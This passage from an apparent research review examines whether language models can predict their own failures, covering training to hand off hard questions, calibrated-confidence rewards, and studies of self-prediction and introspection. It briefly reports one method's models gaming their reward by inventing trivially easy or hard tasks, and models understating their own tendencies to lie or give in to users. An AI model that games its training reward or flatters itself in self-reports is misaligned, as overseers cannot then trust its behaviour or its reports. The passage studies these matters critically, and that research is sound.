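The Qwen models' decisions correlated with their own pass rates at 0.224 to 0.322 when OLMoE's pass rate was held fixed in this way, but with OLMoE's pass rate at only 0.042 to 0.093 when their own were held fixed. Yang and colleagues also built a rule that handed over the same number of problems as each Qwen model, choosing those OLMoE was least likely to solve. The Qwen models' own decisions beat this rule by 0.05 to 0.06 in macro F1, although the rule used 32 marked attempts per problem and the Qwen models had only the problem text. The researchers conclude that the models learned something specific to themselves.

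The results do show that the decisions contain information that OLMoE's results can't supply. But if a weak model like OLMoE fails nearly all the problems above some level of difficulty, its results can't distinguish the moderately hard ones from the very hard ones, whereas a stronger model's results or a general sense of difficulty can.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's decisions depend only on how easy a problem is for models in general, so it has no knowledge of its own peculiarities. Suppose also that this general easiness correlates at 0.4 with the decisions, 0.9 with the model's own pass rate and 0.59 with OLMoE's. The two pass rates then correlate at 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53, which is what Yang and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B and OLMoE. The formula gives the decisions a partial correlation of 0.285 with the model's own pass rate and 0.057 with OLMoE's.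 The real figures for Qwen3-4B were similar, at 0.280 and 0.042 after mathematics training, and 0.322 and 0.063 after science training.

So a model with no self-knowledge could have produced almost exactly the observed pattern. OLMoE is a single weak model, so its pass rates are an unreliable measure of what is hard for all models, even though Yang and colleagues point out that they measured those rates very reliably. Average pass rates over several models, including some at least as capable as the model under test, would be a much stricter control.

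Yang and colleagues also tried giving one Qwen model another's decisions about which questions to accept. The average gap between the share of questions accepted and the solver's accuracy was 4.9 points when the solver used its own decisions and 7.2 points when it used another model's. That advantage comes entirely from the smallest model. The 4B and 8B models' accuracies were closer to the share accepted by the 1.7B model's policy than to the share accepted by their own. They call this evidence only suggestive.

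### Using the decisions

Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, answer the mathematics test questions that the small models handed over. Alone, Qwen3-4B got 69% of the test right and Qwen3-235B got 86%. When Qwen3-4B chose which questions to hand over, it passed on 73 of the 490 and the combined accuracy was 80%, compared with 72% when 73 questions were chosen at random. For Qwen3-1.7B, handing questions over raised accuracy from 60% to 73%, compared with 65% for random choices. The small models had trained on questions from the same collections, so these figures don't measure performance on unseen tasks.

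A further experiment in science shows why knowing one's limits isn't enough for this purpose. Qwen3-1.7B failed 49.1% of attempts, but handing every question to Qwen3-32B could recover only 29.9 percentage points, because on the other 19.2 points the larger model failed too. Handing over a question that is hard for both wastes money. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the reward for matching a label with one based on results:

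reward for solving = the small model's success rate

reward for handing over = the large model's success rate − the cost of the call.

Models trained this way were more accurate than the other practical methods with the same number of calls. When the cost was high, the models stopped handing over questions. The approach requires marked answers from both models.

Yang and colleagues also used the models' decisions to solve or hand over to select training data. They trained models to assess themselves on science questions, then had them score 50,000 medical examination questions. They discarded the fifth of the questions with the lowest training loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct answer, and the fifth with the highest. From the rest, they took those the model was most inclined to hand over. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 2,500 of these raised its accuracy on other medical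 questions from 42% to 57%. Random selection gave 43%, and training on all 50,000 gave 48%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the method was barely better than random selection at most training set sizes. The test had only 500 questions. The method also requires an answer key to calculate the loss.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* trains a model to answer, write an analysis of its uncertainty and then state the probability that its answer is correct. A choice between solving and handing over can't express that probability. The reward combines correctness and the Brier score. Correctness is judged on the answers the model gives at that point in training, so the confidence targets change with the model's ability, whereas Yang's training labels stay fixed.

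The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on either HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about supplied passages, or mathematics. They tested each version on several datasets it had not been trained on, including mathematics for the HotpotQA version and trivia for the mathematics version. The table compares the combined reward with the usual reward for correctness alone. "Familiar" means new questions of the kind used in training.

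| Training | AUROC, familiar / unseen | Calibration error, familiar / unseen | Brier score, unseen | Accuracy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.46 | 53.9% |
| HotpotQA, combined reward | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.21 | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.49 | 52.5% |
| Mathematics, combined reward | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.28 | 50.9% |
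| Mathematics, combined reward after warm-up | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.08 / 0.18 | 0.24 | 43.8% |

After HotpotQA training, discrimination carried over almost completely, but calibration error rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on unseen ones. The mathematics version did worse, and its confidence was less accurate than always stating 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A short supervised warm-up on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty helped, but it lowered accuracy on unseen collections by seven percentage points. The researchers suggest that the model forgot some of what it knew.

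They also trained a separate model to judge the mathematics model's answers. Its AUROC was 0.78 on familiar questions, as good as any version in the table, but fell to 0.55 on unseen collections. The researchers hypothesize that a model judging its own work may generalize better because it can reuse the internal representations that produced the answer. The written analysis contributed less than the reward. Removing the analysis raised the HotpotQA model's calibration error on unseen collections only from 0.21 to 0.26.

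Unlike a SELF-SOLVE decision, this confidence arrives only after the answer, as it did in the work of Kapoor and colleagues.

### Asking whether the model knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. The model earned one point for a right answer and one point if its "yes" or "no" matched the result. If its chance of answering correctly is *p*, replying "yes" earns 2*p* on average and replying "no" always earns 1, so it should reply "yes" when *p* is above 50%. The point for a right answer removes any incentive to fail on purpose.

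Their training method, an evolution strategy, makes many copies of the model and adds different random noise to each copy's weights. It scores the copies on both questions, then shifts the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

new weights = old weights + (α/*N*) Σ (standardized score × noise),

where *N* is the number of copies and α controls the size of the step. Scoring a whole copy at once makes it easy to reward agreement between two separate conversations.

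Park and colleagues measure discrimination with *d*′. They take the share of "yes" replies on questions the model gets right and the share on questions it gets wrong, convert each to a position on a normal distribution, and subtract the second from the first. Zero means no discrimination. Their published rates imply that, before training, Qwen2.5-3B replied "yes" to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, for a *d*′ of 0.29. After training, the shares were 71% and 31%, for a *d*′ of 1.02. Four other small models ended between 0.89 and 0.94, about level with GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not receive this training.

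Some of the learning carried over to another way of expressing ignorance. When Park and colleagues allowed Qwen2.5-3B to reply "I don't know", a format absent from training, its refusals and answers matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%. The questions were still trivia, and refusing more often could account for part of the increase. They also report gains on other question sets and in other languages.

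Their most interesting test used invented facts, because these can't have appeared in the model's original training. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B half of a collection of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. Its *d*′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they interpret as access to newly learned knowledge.

The other figures from that test make this hard to accept. The model got 48.91% of the fictional questions wrong, so replying "no" every time would have matched its results 48.91% of the time. Its replies actually matched 48.97% of the time, down from 53.92% before the self-assessment training. If these figures are right, a *d*′ of 0.65 is possible only if the model replied "yes" to about one question in a thousand. A score that depends on so few replies is very weak evidence of transfer, and a model that replies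 "no" to almost every question would be no use for choosing between jobs.

### Rewarding agreement instead of correct forecasts

All the methods so far need someone to mark the model's answers during training. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) removed that requirement. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, generated tasks that they considered feasible or infeasible for themselves, then judged each task eight times. The reward was the share of judgments that agreed with the majority. If seven of the eight judgments were "feasible", the reward was 7/8.

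In Kale and Dhami's method, the model never attempts the task, so its actual ability has no effect on the reward. Suppose it judges a programming job feasible all eight times but would always fail it. It would still get the maximum reward of 1. A model that called every task feasible would get a perfect score for agreement, regardless of its ability. Yang's method would label the job DELEGATE and give each of those eight judgments −1, and a Brier score would also heavily penalize a confident forecast of success.

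In practice, the models found a related shortcut and started inventing very simple or very complicated tasks, on which agreement was easy. Kale and Dhami filtered out repetitive tasks, tasks containing words such as "image" or "video", and badly formed text. The filters keep the tasks varied but don't connect the judgments to results.

Training for agreement could still improve accuracy if a model's first judgments are more often right than wrong, since it would then strengthen the better answer. But it would equally strengthen a consistent mistake. Steyvers and colleagues instead used the consistency of repeated answers to the question itself. Answers tend to vary when a model is guessing, so their consistency is some evidence of whether they are right. Agreement among repeated judgments of feasibility may only show how stable the model's judgment is.

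The reported gains don't resolve that problem. Over thirty rounds, Llama's score on a test of whether its classifications matched its earlier ones rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, the 28% relative improvement that Kale and Dhami emphasize. This test again measures consistency. They also used SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, on which Llama's F1 rose from 56.1% to 63.1% and Qwen's from 62.2% to 68.3%. Those labels come from outside the model, but a question with no known answer is unanswerable for every model, so recognizing one doesn't require a model to predict which answerable questions it will get wrong.

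This training's main advantage is that a developer could run it on programming tasks nobody has graded. But the reward would be the same whether or not the model's programs worked.

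## Training on some kinds of task and testing on kinds left out

Developers often have to choose a model for a type of work before any particular job arrives, so they need a forecast of how well it will do on the whole type. Kim and Moon tested such forecasts in models that take images as well as text. They then trained three of the models on the models' own results for some kinds of visual task and asked them to forecast their performance on kinds left out of the training. This is probably the most direct test yet of whether a model's learned knowledge of its weaknesses carries over. The trained models predicted their average accuracy on the new kinds about right, but they did little better than chance at predicting which kinds would be harder for them.

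### Forecasts before any answers

Kim and Moon took 12,855 questions from 19 existing test collections and sorted them into 13 kinds, such as counting objects, reading text, judging which of two things is closer, and solving mathematics problems with diagrams. They gave the questions to 27 open-weight models with between 2 and 31 billion parameters, and to six proprietary models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They scored forecasts on only 11 of the kinds. They excluded one kind because the models' ranking was inconsistent across source collections, and another because the models' scores hardly differed.

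For each kind of question, Kim and Moon gave the model the name, a one-sentence definition and two examples with their images, then asked what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind it would answer correctly. They averaged the replies to three wordings of the prompt, and turned hidden reasoning off or to its lowest setting where they could.

The 26 open models that kept to the reply format forecast an average score of 84% but scored 72%, and 23 of them were overconfident. The strongest proprietary models were underconfident. Gemini 3.8 Flash's forecasts were 12 points too low and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 18 points too low. GPT-6.1 Terra was almost exactly right on average, with a forecast of 86% and a score of 87%. But its lowest forecast was for finding small details in large images, which was one of its best kinds of task, with a score of 94%.

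To test whether forecasts ranked kinds of task correctly, Kim and Moon compared the kinds in pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. They used the seven kinds on which a model's relative strength was consistent across source collections. The open models' forecasts correctly identified the harder kind in 52% of cases, where chance is 50%. Predictions based on the other open models' average accuracy were right in 94%, which no open model's forecasts matched. When models were asked directly which of two kinds they would do better on, only 42% of their choices were right.

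A developer with ungraded work would have no such average to use. But the figure shows that the models mostly shared the same ordering, so a model could have got most pairs right without any knowledge specific to itself.

Some of the failure may come from the examples in the prompt. Kim and Moon picked short questions, which can make a hard kind look easy. One of the two examples for expert-level questions asks which letter in a picture represents oxygen. With other examples, the forecasts identified the harder kind 58% to 68% of the time, which is better but still far below 94%. The models also didn't seem to judge how well they would do by trying the examples, since the average forecast stayed between 84.2% and 84.5% whether the model had answered them correctly or not.

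The models did have a slight ability to predict general difficulty. When Kim and Moon asked about "a typical vision-language model" instead of the model itself, the replies matched the general order of difficulty in 60% of pairs, up from 46%. These replies also matched the model's own order slightly better (59%) than its forecasts about itself did.

The partial correlation, which removes whatever the other models' average explains, averaged +0.12 for the open models (95% interval −0.03 to +0.28). When Kim and Moon replaced each model's forecasts with those that other models had made about themselves, the average was −0.01. The interval for the difference just includes zero, and with other example questions the +0.12 fell to between +0.02 and +0.05. Untrained forecasts therefore contain little model-specific knowledge, if any.

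The models' forecasts missed even the main difference among the models, which is whether a model is relatively better at perception, such as reading text and counting, or at reasoning, such as mathematics with diagrams. Only 14 of the 26 models correctly forecast which they were relatively better at, about as many as would be expected by chance. On average, the models forecast that they would do 7 points better on reasoning tasks than on perception tasks, but they did 10 points better on perception tasks.

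Kim and Moon also asked the models to predict how their accuracy would change as images got worse or more crowded. Of the 27 open models, 22 gave nearly the same forecast for counting 21 to 50 objects as for counting one to three, but every open model's accuracy fell by more than it had predicted. For blurred or partly covered images, most models predicted too large a drop. Many expected their accuracy to fall to zero, even though guesses on multiple-choice questions are sometimes right.

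Kim and Moon turned reasoning on for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and it helped both. Qwen's average forecast moved from 7 points above its accuracy to 2 points below. Its forecasts identified the harder kind of task in 56% of pairs, up from 21%, and Gemma's did so in 78%, up from 64%. But when prompted to choose between two kinds, neither model did better than about chance.

### A record of past answers

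A model might forecast better if it could see how it had done before. Kim and Moon added 2, 5 or 15 of the model's earlier answers on the same kind of task to the prompt. With 15 graded answers, the average error of the forecasts fell from 22 percentage points to 12. With the same answers ungraded, it fell only to 19, so a model learns little about how well it is doing from seeing its ungraded work.

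Even with marks, the models mostly repeated how often they had been right. A single line giving the number of correct answers worked about as well as the full record of 15. Using the record's success rate as the forecast would have cut the error to 9 points. When a model's forecast differed from the success rate in the single line, it was higher 89% of the time.

Kim and Moon also gave the model another model's record and told it the record was its own. For every 10 points of difference between the two records, the forecast moved 5.4 points towards the false record. The forecasts depend on the results in the prompt, even when another model produced them.

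### Training with whole kinds left out

A record covers only the kind of task it comes from. Kim and Moon tested whether results on some kinds can teach a model about others by training Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights. They split the 13 kinds of task into 31 finer ones by source collection and added 109 image conditions, such as text-reading questions at a quarter of the original resolution.

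They then divided the kinds of task into four groups, called folds. All three counting kinds, for example, were in the same fold. For each fold, they trained a separate copy of the model on the kinds in the other three folds and tested it on the kinds in that fold. Each copy trained on 21 to 25 kinds.

Each copy was trained on about 1,600 prompts. In half of them, the copy had to give a percentage, and the target was the model's measured accuracy. In the other half, it had to choose which of two kinds of task, or which of two image conditions, the model would do better on.

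As a control, Kim and Moon trained more copies in the same way, but on a different model's accuracy. They chose a model whose overall accuracy was within 10 points of the trained model's and whose strengths and weaknesses were as different as possible from the trained model's.

The table gives the results on unseen kinds of task. The second column is the average forecast minus the actual accuracy. The third is how often the model correctly chose which of two unseen kinds it would do better on, again with more weight on larger gaps.

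| Model and training | Overestimate (points) | Right choices (%) | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | +15.6 | 48 | +0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, own results | +2.3 | 53 | −0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, another model's results | −7.5 | 61 | −0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B, untrained | +12.8 | 57 | +0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B, own results | −0.9 | 48 | −0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B, another model's results | −9.1 | 63 | −0.11 |
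| GLM-4.6V-Flash, untrained | +14.8 | 50 | −0.01 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, own results | +0.2 | 68 | +0.36 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, another model's results | +7.6 | 52 | +0.40 |

Training a model on its own results removed nearly all its overestimation. Training it on another model's results moved its forecasts towards that model's accuracy, so Qwen and Gemma became underconfident after training on results from GLM, which is less accurate. Kim and Moon conclude that a model learns its own level of accuracy and applies it to kinds of task it hasn't trained on.

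However, forecasts can be right on average without being adjusted to new kinds of task. Suppose a model's accuracy on four kinds of task is 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%, and for each kind, a copy trained on the other three forecasts their average accuracy. The forecasts are about 63%, 67%, 73% and 77%. They average 70%, which matches the true average, but each is wrong by 13 to 27 points and the order is backwards. When the average forecast across all the folds is close to the average accuracy, the copies may have learned only how often the model was right in training, which would give a poor forecast for a new kind that was much harder.

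This effect may also have pushed some of the partial correlations below zero, because they combine forecasts from copies trained on different folds. It doesn't affect the choices, since both kinds of task in a pair come from the same fold.

The models' choices barely improved with training. Averaged over the three models, they were right 52% of the time before training, 56% after training on the model's own results and 59% after training on another model's. Choosing by the other models' average accuracy was right in at least 94% of the same pairs. In some pairs, a model's own order was the reverse of the general order, so only knowledge specific to that model could help. On those pairs, the models trained on their own results were right 39% to 63% of the time, which is around chance.

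GLM's partial correlation rose from about zero to +0.36 after it trained on its own results, and to +0.40 when it trained instead on the results of a model that tends to be strong where GLM is weak. Without this second run as a control, the first increase would look like GLM learning its particular weaknesses.

Results were similar in the image conditions. Overestimation fell from 15–33 points to 3–9 points, and the models chose correctly in 66–70% of pairs, compared with 59–68% before. Two of the three models did better after training on their own results than on the other model's, but this advantage disappeared with a second comparison model.

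The experiment is a weaker test of self-knowledge than it appears, because the trained models didn't learn which kinds of task are hard for models in general either. If they had, they would have chosen correctly in over 90% of pairs. Training that fails to teach the general order of difficulty is unlikely to teach the finer exceptions to it, so the result doesn't show that a model can't learn them.

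### Deciding what to hand over

Forecasts that are poor overall can still be useful for a decision. Kim and Moon simulated a model handing questions over to a stronger system, starting with the kind on which the model predicted its lowest accuracy. They counted every question handed over as correct and averaged the combined accuracy over every possible number of handovers. On their scale, a random order scores 0, ordering the kinds by the model's actual accuracy, lowest first, scores 1, and the reverse of that order scores −1.

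The untrained open models scored 0.02 on average. For the three trained models, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.59 after training on their own results, and to 0.49 after training on another model's results. Ordering the kinds of task by other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

Most of the rise to 0.59 came from GLM, which went from −0.48 to 0.74, while the other two gained 0.12 and 0.13. Gemma scored 0.29 after training on its own results but 0.70 after training on another model's. Because results vary this much across three models, the difference between 0.59 and 0.49 is weak evidence that a model's own results are better to train on.

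Hand-off scores improved more than the choices between pairs did. The hand-offs relied on stated percentages for 11 broad kinds of task, while the choices were answers to direct questions about finer kinds. The larger improvement suggests that the percentages carried some information about ordering that the choices didn't.

A second decision was how small an image the model could request to save money without losing more accuracy than a user would tolerate. Kim and Moon measured how many levels of image quality separated the model's choice from the best one. The untrained open models were 1.6 levels away on average. Training the three models to predict how many points their accuracy would drop brought them from 1.7 levels away to 1.0. Training them on another model's drops brought them to 1.2, and training them on the other models' average drops brought them to 0.7. Training them to state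 their accuracy left them at 1.7, so the training had to match the decision.

### What a few unmarked answers reveal

Asking for a forecast isn't the only way to get information from a model. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind without marking them, and looked at its answer probability. They took the geometric mean of the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ that the model assigned to the *n* tokens of its reply,

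(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

so that a long reply wouldn't score lower just for its length, and averaged it over the five questions.

A model's answer probability was a better guide to its particular strengths and weaknesses than its forecasts. The partial correlation for answer probability averaged +0.26 across the 26 open models and was positive for 23 of them, while the forecasts averaged +0.12. Using all the questions of a kind raised the answer-probability average to +0.36. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions scored −0.01, so the information doesn't come from the questions alone. Only 17 of the 26 models scored higher on answer probability than on their forecasts.

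Two proprietary models also make these probabilities available. With five questions per kind, the probabilities scored +0.46 for GPT-6 Luna and +0.16 for GPT-6.1 Terra, while the models' forecasts scored −0.03 and −0.45. When Kim and Moon asked the open models, right after each answer, how likely it was to be correct, the replies scored only +0.13, so they left out much of the information in the answer probabilities.

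Answer probability is still a poor way to decide which kinds of work to hand over. It scored 0.11 on the hand-off test with five questions per kind and 0.22 with all of them, far below the 0.84 from other models' results. The partial correlation removes shared difficulty, but shared difficulty determines most of the order of the kinds of task, and answer probability evidently tracks it badly from one kind to another. Removing shared difficulty also requires other models' marked results, which a developer with unmarked work doesn't have.

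Kim and Moon tried to train Qwen3.5-9B to express the signal in words. The model was given five of its earlier answers on one kind of task, not marked right or wrong, and learned to state its accuracy on that kind of task. On unseen image conditions, its statements matched its own weaknesses more closely than when it was trained on other models' accuracy. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to read the same five answers, did about as well, so the information may have been in the written answers and available to any model. On unseen kinds of task, neither model's statements showed the signal.

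### Why the results for single questions look better

The text studies were more encouraging. After training on mathematics or science questions, the models Yang and colleagues tested were more likely to hand over programming problems they would fail than ones they would solve. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast, but nobody has varied one of them while holding the rest fixed, so any explanation is partly conjecture.

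Part of the conflict may only reflect how strong the controls were. Yang and colleagues' evidence of model-specific knowledge depends mainly on one weaker comparison model, and a general sense of difficulty could have produced the same figures. Kim and Moon's controls are much harder to beat, because they use the average of many other models and copies trained on the results of a model of similar ability. Against controls that strong, the text models might not have shown any model-specific knowledge either. But the controls can't explain why the text models separated problems they could solve from ones they couldn't while the image models failed to order kinds of task, because neither result depends on a comparison with other models.

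A model can predict which questions it will get right without knowing which kinds of task it is worse at, because each question contains clues to its own difficulty. Suppose a model answers 100 chart questions and 100 counting questions, and half of each look easy. It solves 90% of the easy-looking chart questions and 50% of the other chart questions, but only 70% of the easy-looking counting questions and 30% of the other counting questions. If it forecasts 80% for every easy-looking question and 40% for the rest, its AUROC over all 200 questions is 0.71. Yet its average forecast is 60% for both kinds, so its forecasts don't reflect that counting is harder for it.

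A question also gives the model a signal it can use, such as how consistent its answers are. The models that Yax and colleagues trained learned early to track this consistency, and that ability carried over to other datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and mostly on questions similar to the training ones. A model forecasting its performance on a whole kind of task has no such signal except what the two examples provide, and the untrained models' forecasts didn't depend on whether they could answer those examples. The answer-probability result also fits this explanation, because model-specific information appeared only once the models had questions to answer.

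This seems the most plausible reason for the gap in ordering. An experiment could test it by training one model to forecast single questions, averaging its forecasts over each unseen kind of task, and comparing the resulting order of the kinds with the order given by forecasts about whole kinds. Neither Kim and Moon nor Yang and colleagues did this.

**Modality.** Images may make it harder for a model to know its own weaknesses, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of the difficulty, because text models have similar trouble. A model has to perceive an image before it can reason about it, and Kim and Moon point out that it may not notice when it perceives the image wrongly. But most of the text models that Ren and colleagues tested couldn't rate their own skill at a type of task, and Moran and Whiting found no model-specific knowledge in 20 untrained text models' confidence about single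 questions.

The 1,600 training prompts contain much less information than their number suggests. The targets for kinds of task came from only 21 to 25 accuracy figures, and the prompts about pairs add no information because their answers follow from the same figures. Yang and colleagues had a separate label for each of more than 2,000 questions. A couple of dozen figures are enough to learn an average, but many rules for predicting which kinds are harder would fit them equally well. A model might do better on photographs than on diagrams, on multiple choice than on free answers, or on short questions than on long ones. This would explain why the models learned their overall accuracy but not which kinds they do better on. The image conditions provided more figures, but these came in closely related series, such as the same questions at six resolutions. Nobody has repeated the experiment with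 hundreds of kinds, so this explanation is also a conjecture, though a strong one.

Kim and Moon used supervised training with LoRA, while Yang and colleagues got their best results with reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on science questions, two models had a macro F1 of 0.51 and 0.54 after supervised LoRA training, and 0.66 and 0.67 after reinforcement learning. The short analysis that their models write before deciding probably doesn't explain the gap, since putting the decision first lowered macro F1 by less than 0.05.

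Supervised LoRA training can work well on single questions, though. Yax and colleagues used it on ten models, with about 10,000 to 100,000 training questions per dataset, and the trained confidence had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of training. So the method doesn't rule out transfer, but it may need far more targets than Kim and Moon had. Kim and Moon accept that other methods might do better and mention the evolution strategy that Park and colleagues used for trivia questions, but they didn't try it or reinforcement learning on whole kinds of task.

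## Whether a model's predictions are about itself or about models in general

A model that correctly predicts its failures on new tasks may have learned about itself, or it may have learned which tasks are hard for models in general. Its accuracy alone can't show which, so researchers compare its predictions with another model's. Kadavath and colleagues used this comparison in 2022, and in October 2024 Binder and colleagues applied it to models' predictions of their own output. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own output better than other models could, at least when the output was very short. Later studies of harder predictions have mostly failed to find such an advantage.

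### Two models trained on one record

Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer 30,000 hypothetical questions about its own output. A question might quote the start of a sentence and ask for the second character of the text Llama would add. The researchers determined the correct answer by giving Llama the same opening in a separate conversation and looking at what it wrote. Llama had to answer the questions without writing out any reasoning.

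They then trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's output. Both models predicted what Llama would write on datasets that neither had trained on. The researchers repeated the experiment with the roles reversed.

| Model making the prediction | Accuracy in predicting Llama | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

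Each model was better than the other at predicting itself. The reversal matters because one model may simply be better at such questions, or one model's output may be easier to predict. Write A→B for model A's accuracy in predicting model B. Then

average own-model advantage = ½ [(A→A − B→A) + (B→B − A→B)].

If A is generally better at prediction, it predicts both itself (A→A) and B (A→B) more accurately, so the effect cancels. Any difference in how predictable the two models are also cancels. Here the advantage is the average of 16.7 and 12.8, or about 15 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't help it catch up.

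In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own output. On prompts where its output had changed, its predictions matched the new output 35.4% of the time and the old output 21.7%. So its predictions partly changed along with its behaviour. A self-assessment that did the same would be much less likely to go out of date as a model's abilities changed.

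Models lacked this advantage on some tasks. When asked about a property of a long output, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model internally works out the start of its answer and infers the property from that, which would work only for short outputs. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer when a user challenged it 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour did so 76.5% of the time. Both were far above the 50% baseline, but Llama had no advantage. The training also didn't consistently improve models' performance on wider tests of self-knowledge or on coordinating with copies of themselves.

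Predicting failure also differs from predicting a feature of the output, such as its second character, because whether an answer is correct depends on the facts as well as on the answer. A model might correctly predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia and still be confident that Sydney is right.

Binder and colleagues propose two signs of introspection in models that predict their own correctness. One is the own-model advantage, and the other is success on questions very different from those in training, because links between a question's features and the chance of a right answer are unlikely to hold there. I think the second sign is much weaker than the first. Problems with many steps are harder than problems with few in mathematics, science and programming, for nearly every model. A model could learn this from its own graded results and use it to predict its correctness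 in new subjects without knowing anything specific to itself.

### Reports about oneself and about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations. Only one evaluation, Capability, measures how often a model answers correctly. The others measure tendencies, such as lying under pressure or giving up a right answer when a user disagrees. The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions, such as school subjects, and correlated each model's rates across these conditions with its predictions. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the rates, and 0 means that they don't help to tell which conditions have higher rates.

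| Source of the prediction | All evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given a description | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Average of what other models predicted about themselves, given the exact test questions | +0.35 | +0.62 |
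| Average of other models' actual results | +0.53 | +0.83 |

When shown the exact questions, a model predicted about as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" as when asked about itself. The difference was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03).

The +0.35 from other models' predictions is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because averaging several models' predictions cancels out some of their individual errors, while a self-prediction comes from only one model. A fairer test compares each model's predictions with its own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. The correlation was +0.27 for the model's own behaviour and +0.25 for other models', so the predictions fitted other models almost as well as the model that made them.

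A model asked about itself may deny doing anything bad. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to a disagreeing user 0% of the time in every subject, so its predictions couldn't rank the subjects. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, predictions made from only a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself than when it was about AI in general. On Capability, where a high rate is good, predictions were higher when the question was about the model itself. Someone who wants a less flattering forecast of a model's accuracy could therefore ask it about AI agents in general.

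Giving a model its own past results didn't reveal any special access to its own behaviour either. Its predictions correlated at +0.19 with its behaviour on other conditions, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, reached +0.28. When six models read one another's records, each predicted no better from its own record than from the others'.

Predictions based on the exact questions still had a small positive correlation with the model's behaviour after controlling for other models' average behaviour (+0.12, 95% interval +0.05 to +0.20). Most of this correlation came from two evaluations, one on demographic bias and one on giving in to users. Blandfort and Pawar caution that anything the other models' average misses can improve this correlation, including general knowledge that isn't about the model itself. More capable models weren't detectably better at describing themselves, though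 the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

### An accuracy test with little to find

For anyone interested in weaknesses, Capability is the relevant evaluation, and it is also the one where a failure to find self-knowledge means least. It covers 57 subjects with 20 questions each, of which Blandfort and Pawar kept 23 subjects for the final test. They estimate the model-specific share of the variation as

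1 − (*r* / *c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's results and other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could expect. The ceiling is below 1 because measured rates are noisy. With 20 questions, the measured success rate in a subject with a true rate of 80% is typically off by about 9 points.

The share for Capability is about 0.04 and *r* is 0.83, so the ceiling must be roughly 0.85. A model that correctly predicted all its peculiarities could therefore beat the other models' average by only about 0.02, which this experiment could hardly detect.

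This doesn't explain why models scored only +0.06 from a description alone, because nearly all the reliable variation was in difficulty shared across models, and they failed to predict that too. Kim and Moon's image models failed in the same way on whole kinds of visual task.

Models predicted their performance across subjects much better when they saw the exact questions, which may help explain why forecasts about single questions seem to carry over better than forecasts about whole kinds of task. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a prediction on each question and scored the averages for each subject. Without any training, the same models' score on the same subjects rose from +0.06 to +0.43. It rose about as much, from +0.10 to +0.40, when they were asked about AI in general, so the gain seems to come from reading the questions. Some of the gain reflects luck in the sample, because the same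 20 questions were used to measure the model's accuracy in each subject. But the result supports the idea that a model can rank subjects better by judging questions than by judging the subject's name.

While developing their methods, the researchers asked models to predict the accuracy of a different, named model. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own accuracy better (+0.28) than the named model's (+0.21). A model may therefore use its own reaction to a question whichever model it is asked about. This reaction would be a kind of model-specific information, but the evidence is thin, because the related advantage in self-prediction on Capability nearly disappeared in the final test.

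### Training on a model's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models about themselves. They used 151 categories of questions about behaviour and attitudes from an Anthropic collection, and measured how much each model tends to say "yes" in each category. For example, if a model expresses a liking for risk in 80% of the questions where "yes" would express it, but in only 50% of those where "no" would, its gap for that category is 30 points. These gaps barely correlate across models, so general knowledge of AI is little help in predicting them.

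They made three training sets from the models' own behaviour:

- **Rates.** The model sees several example questions of one kind and predicts how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes".
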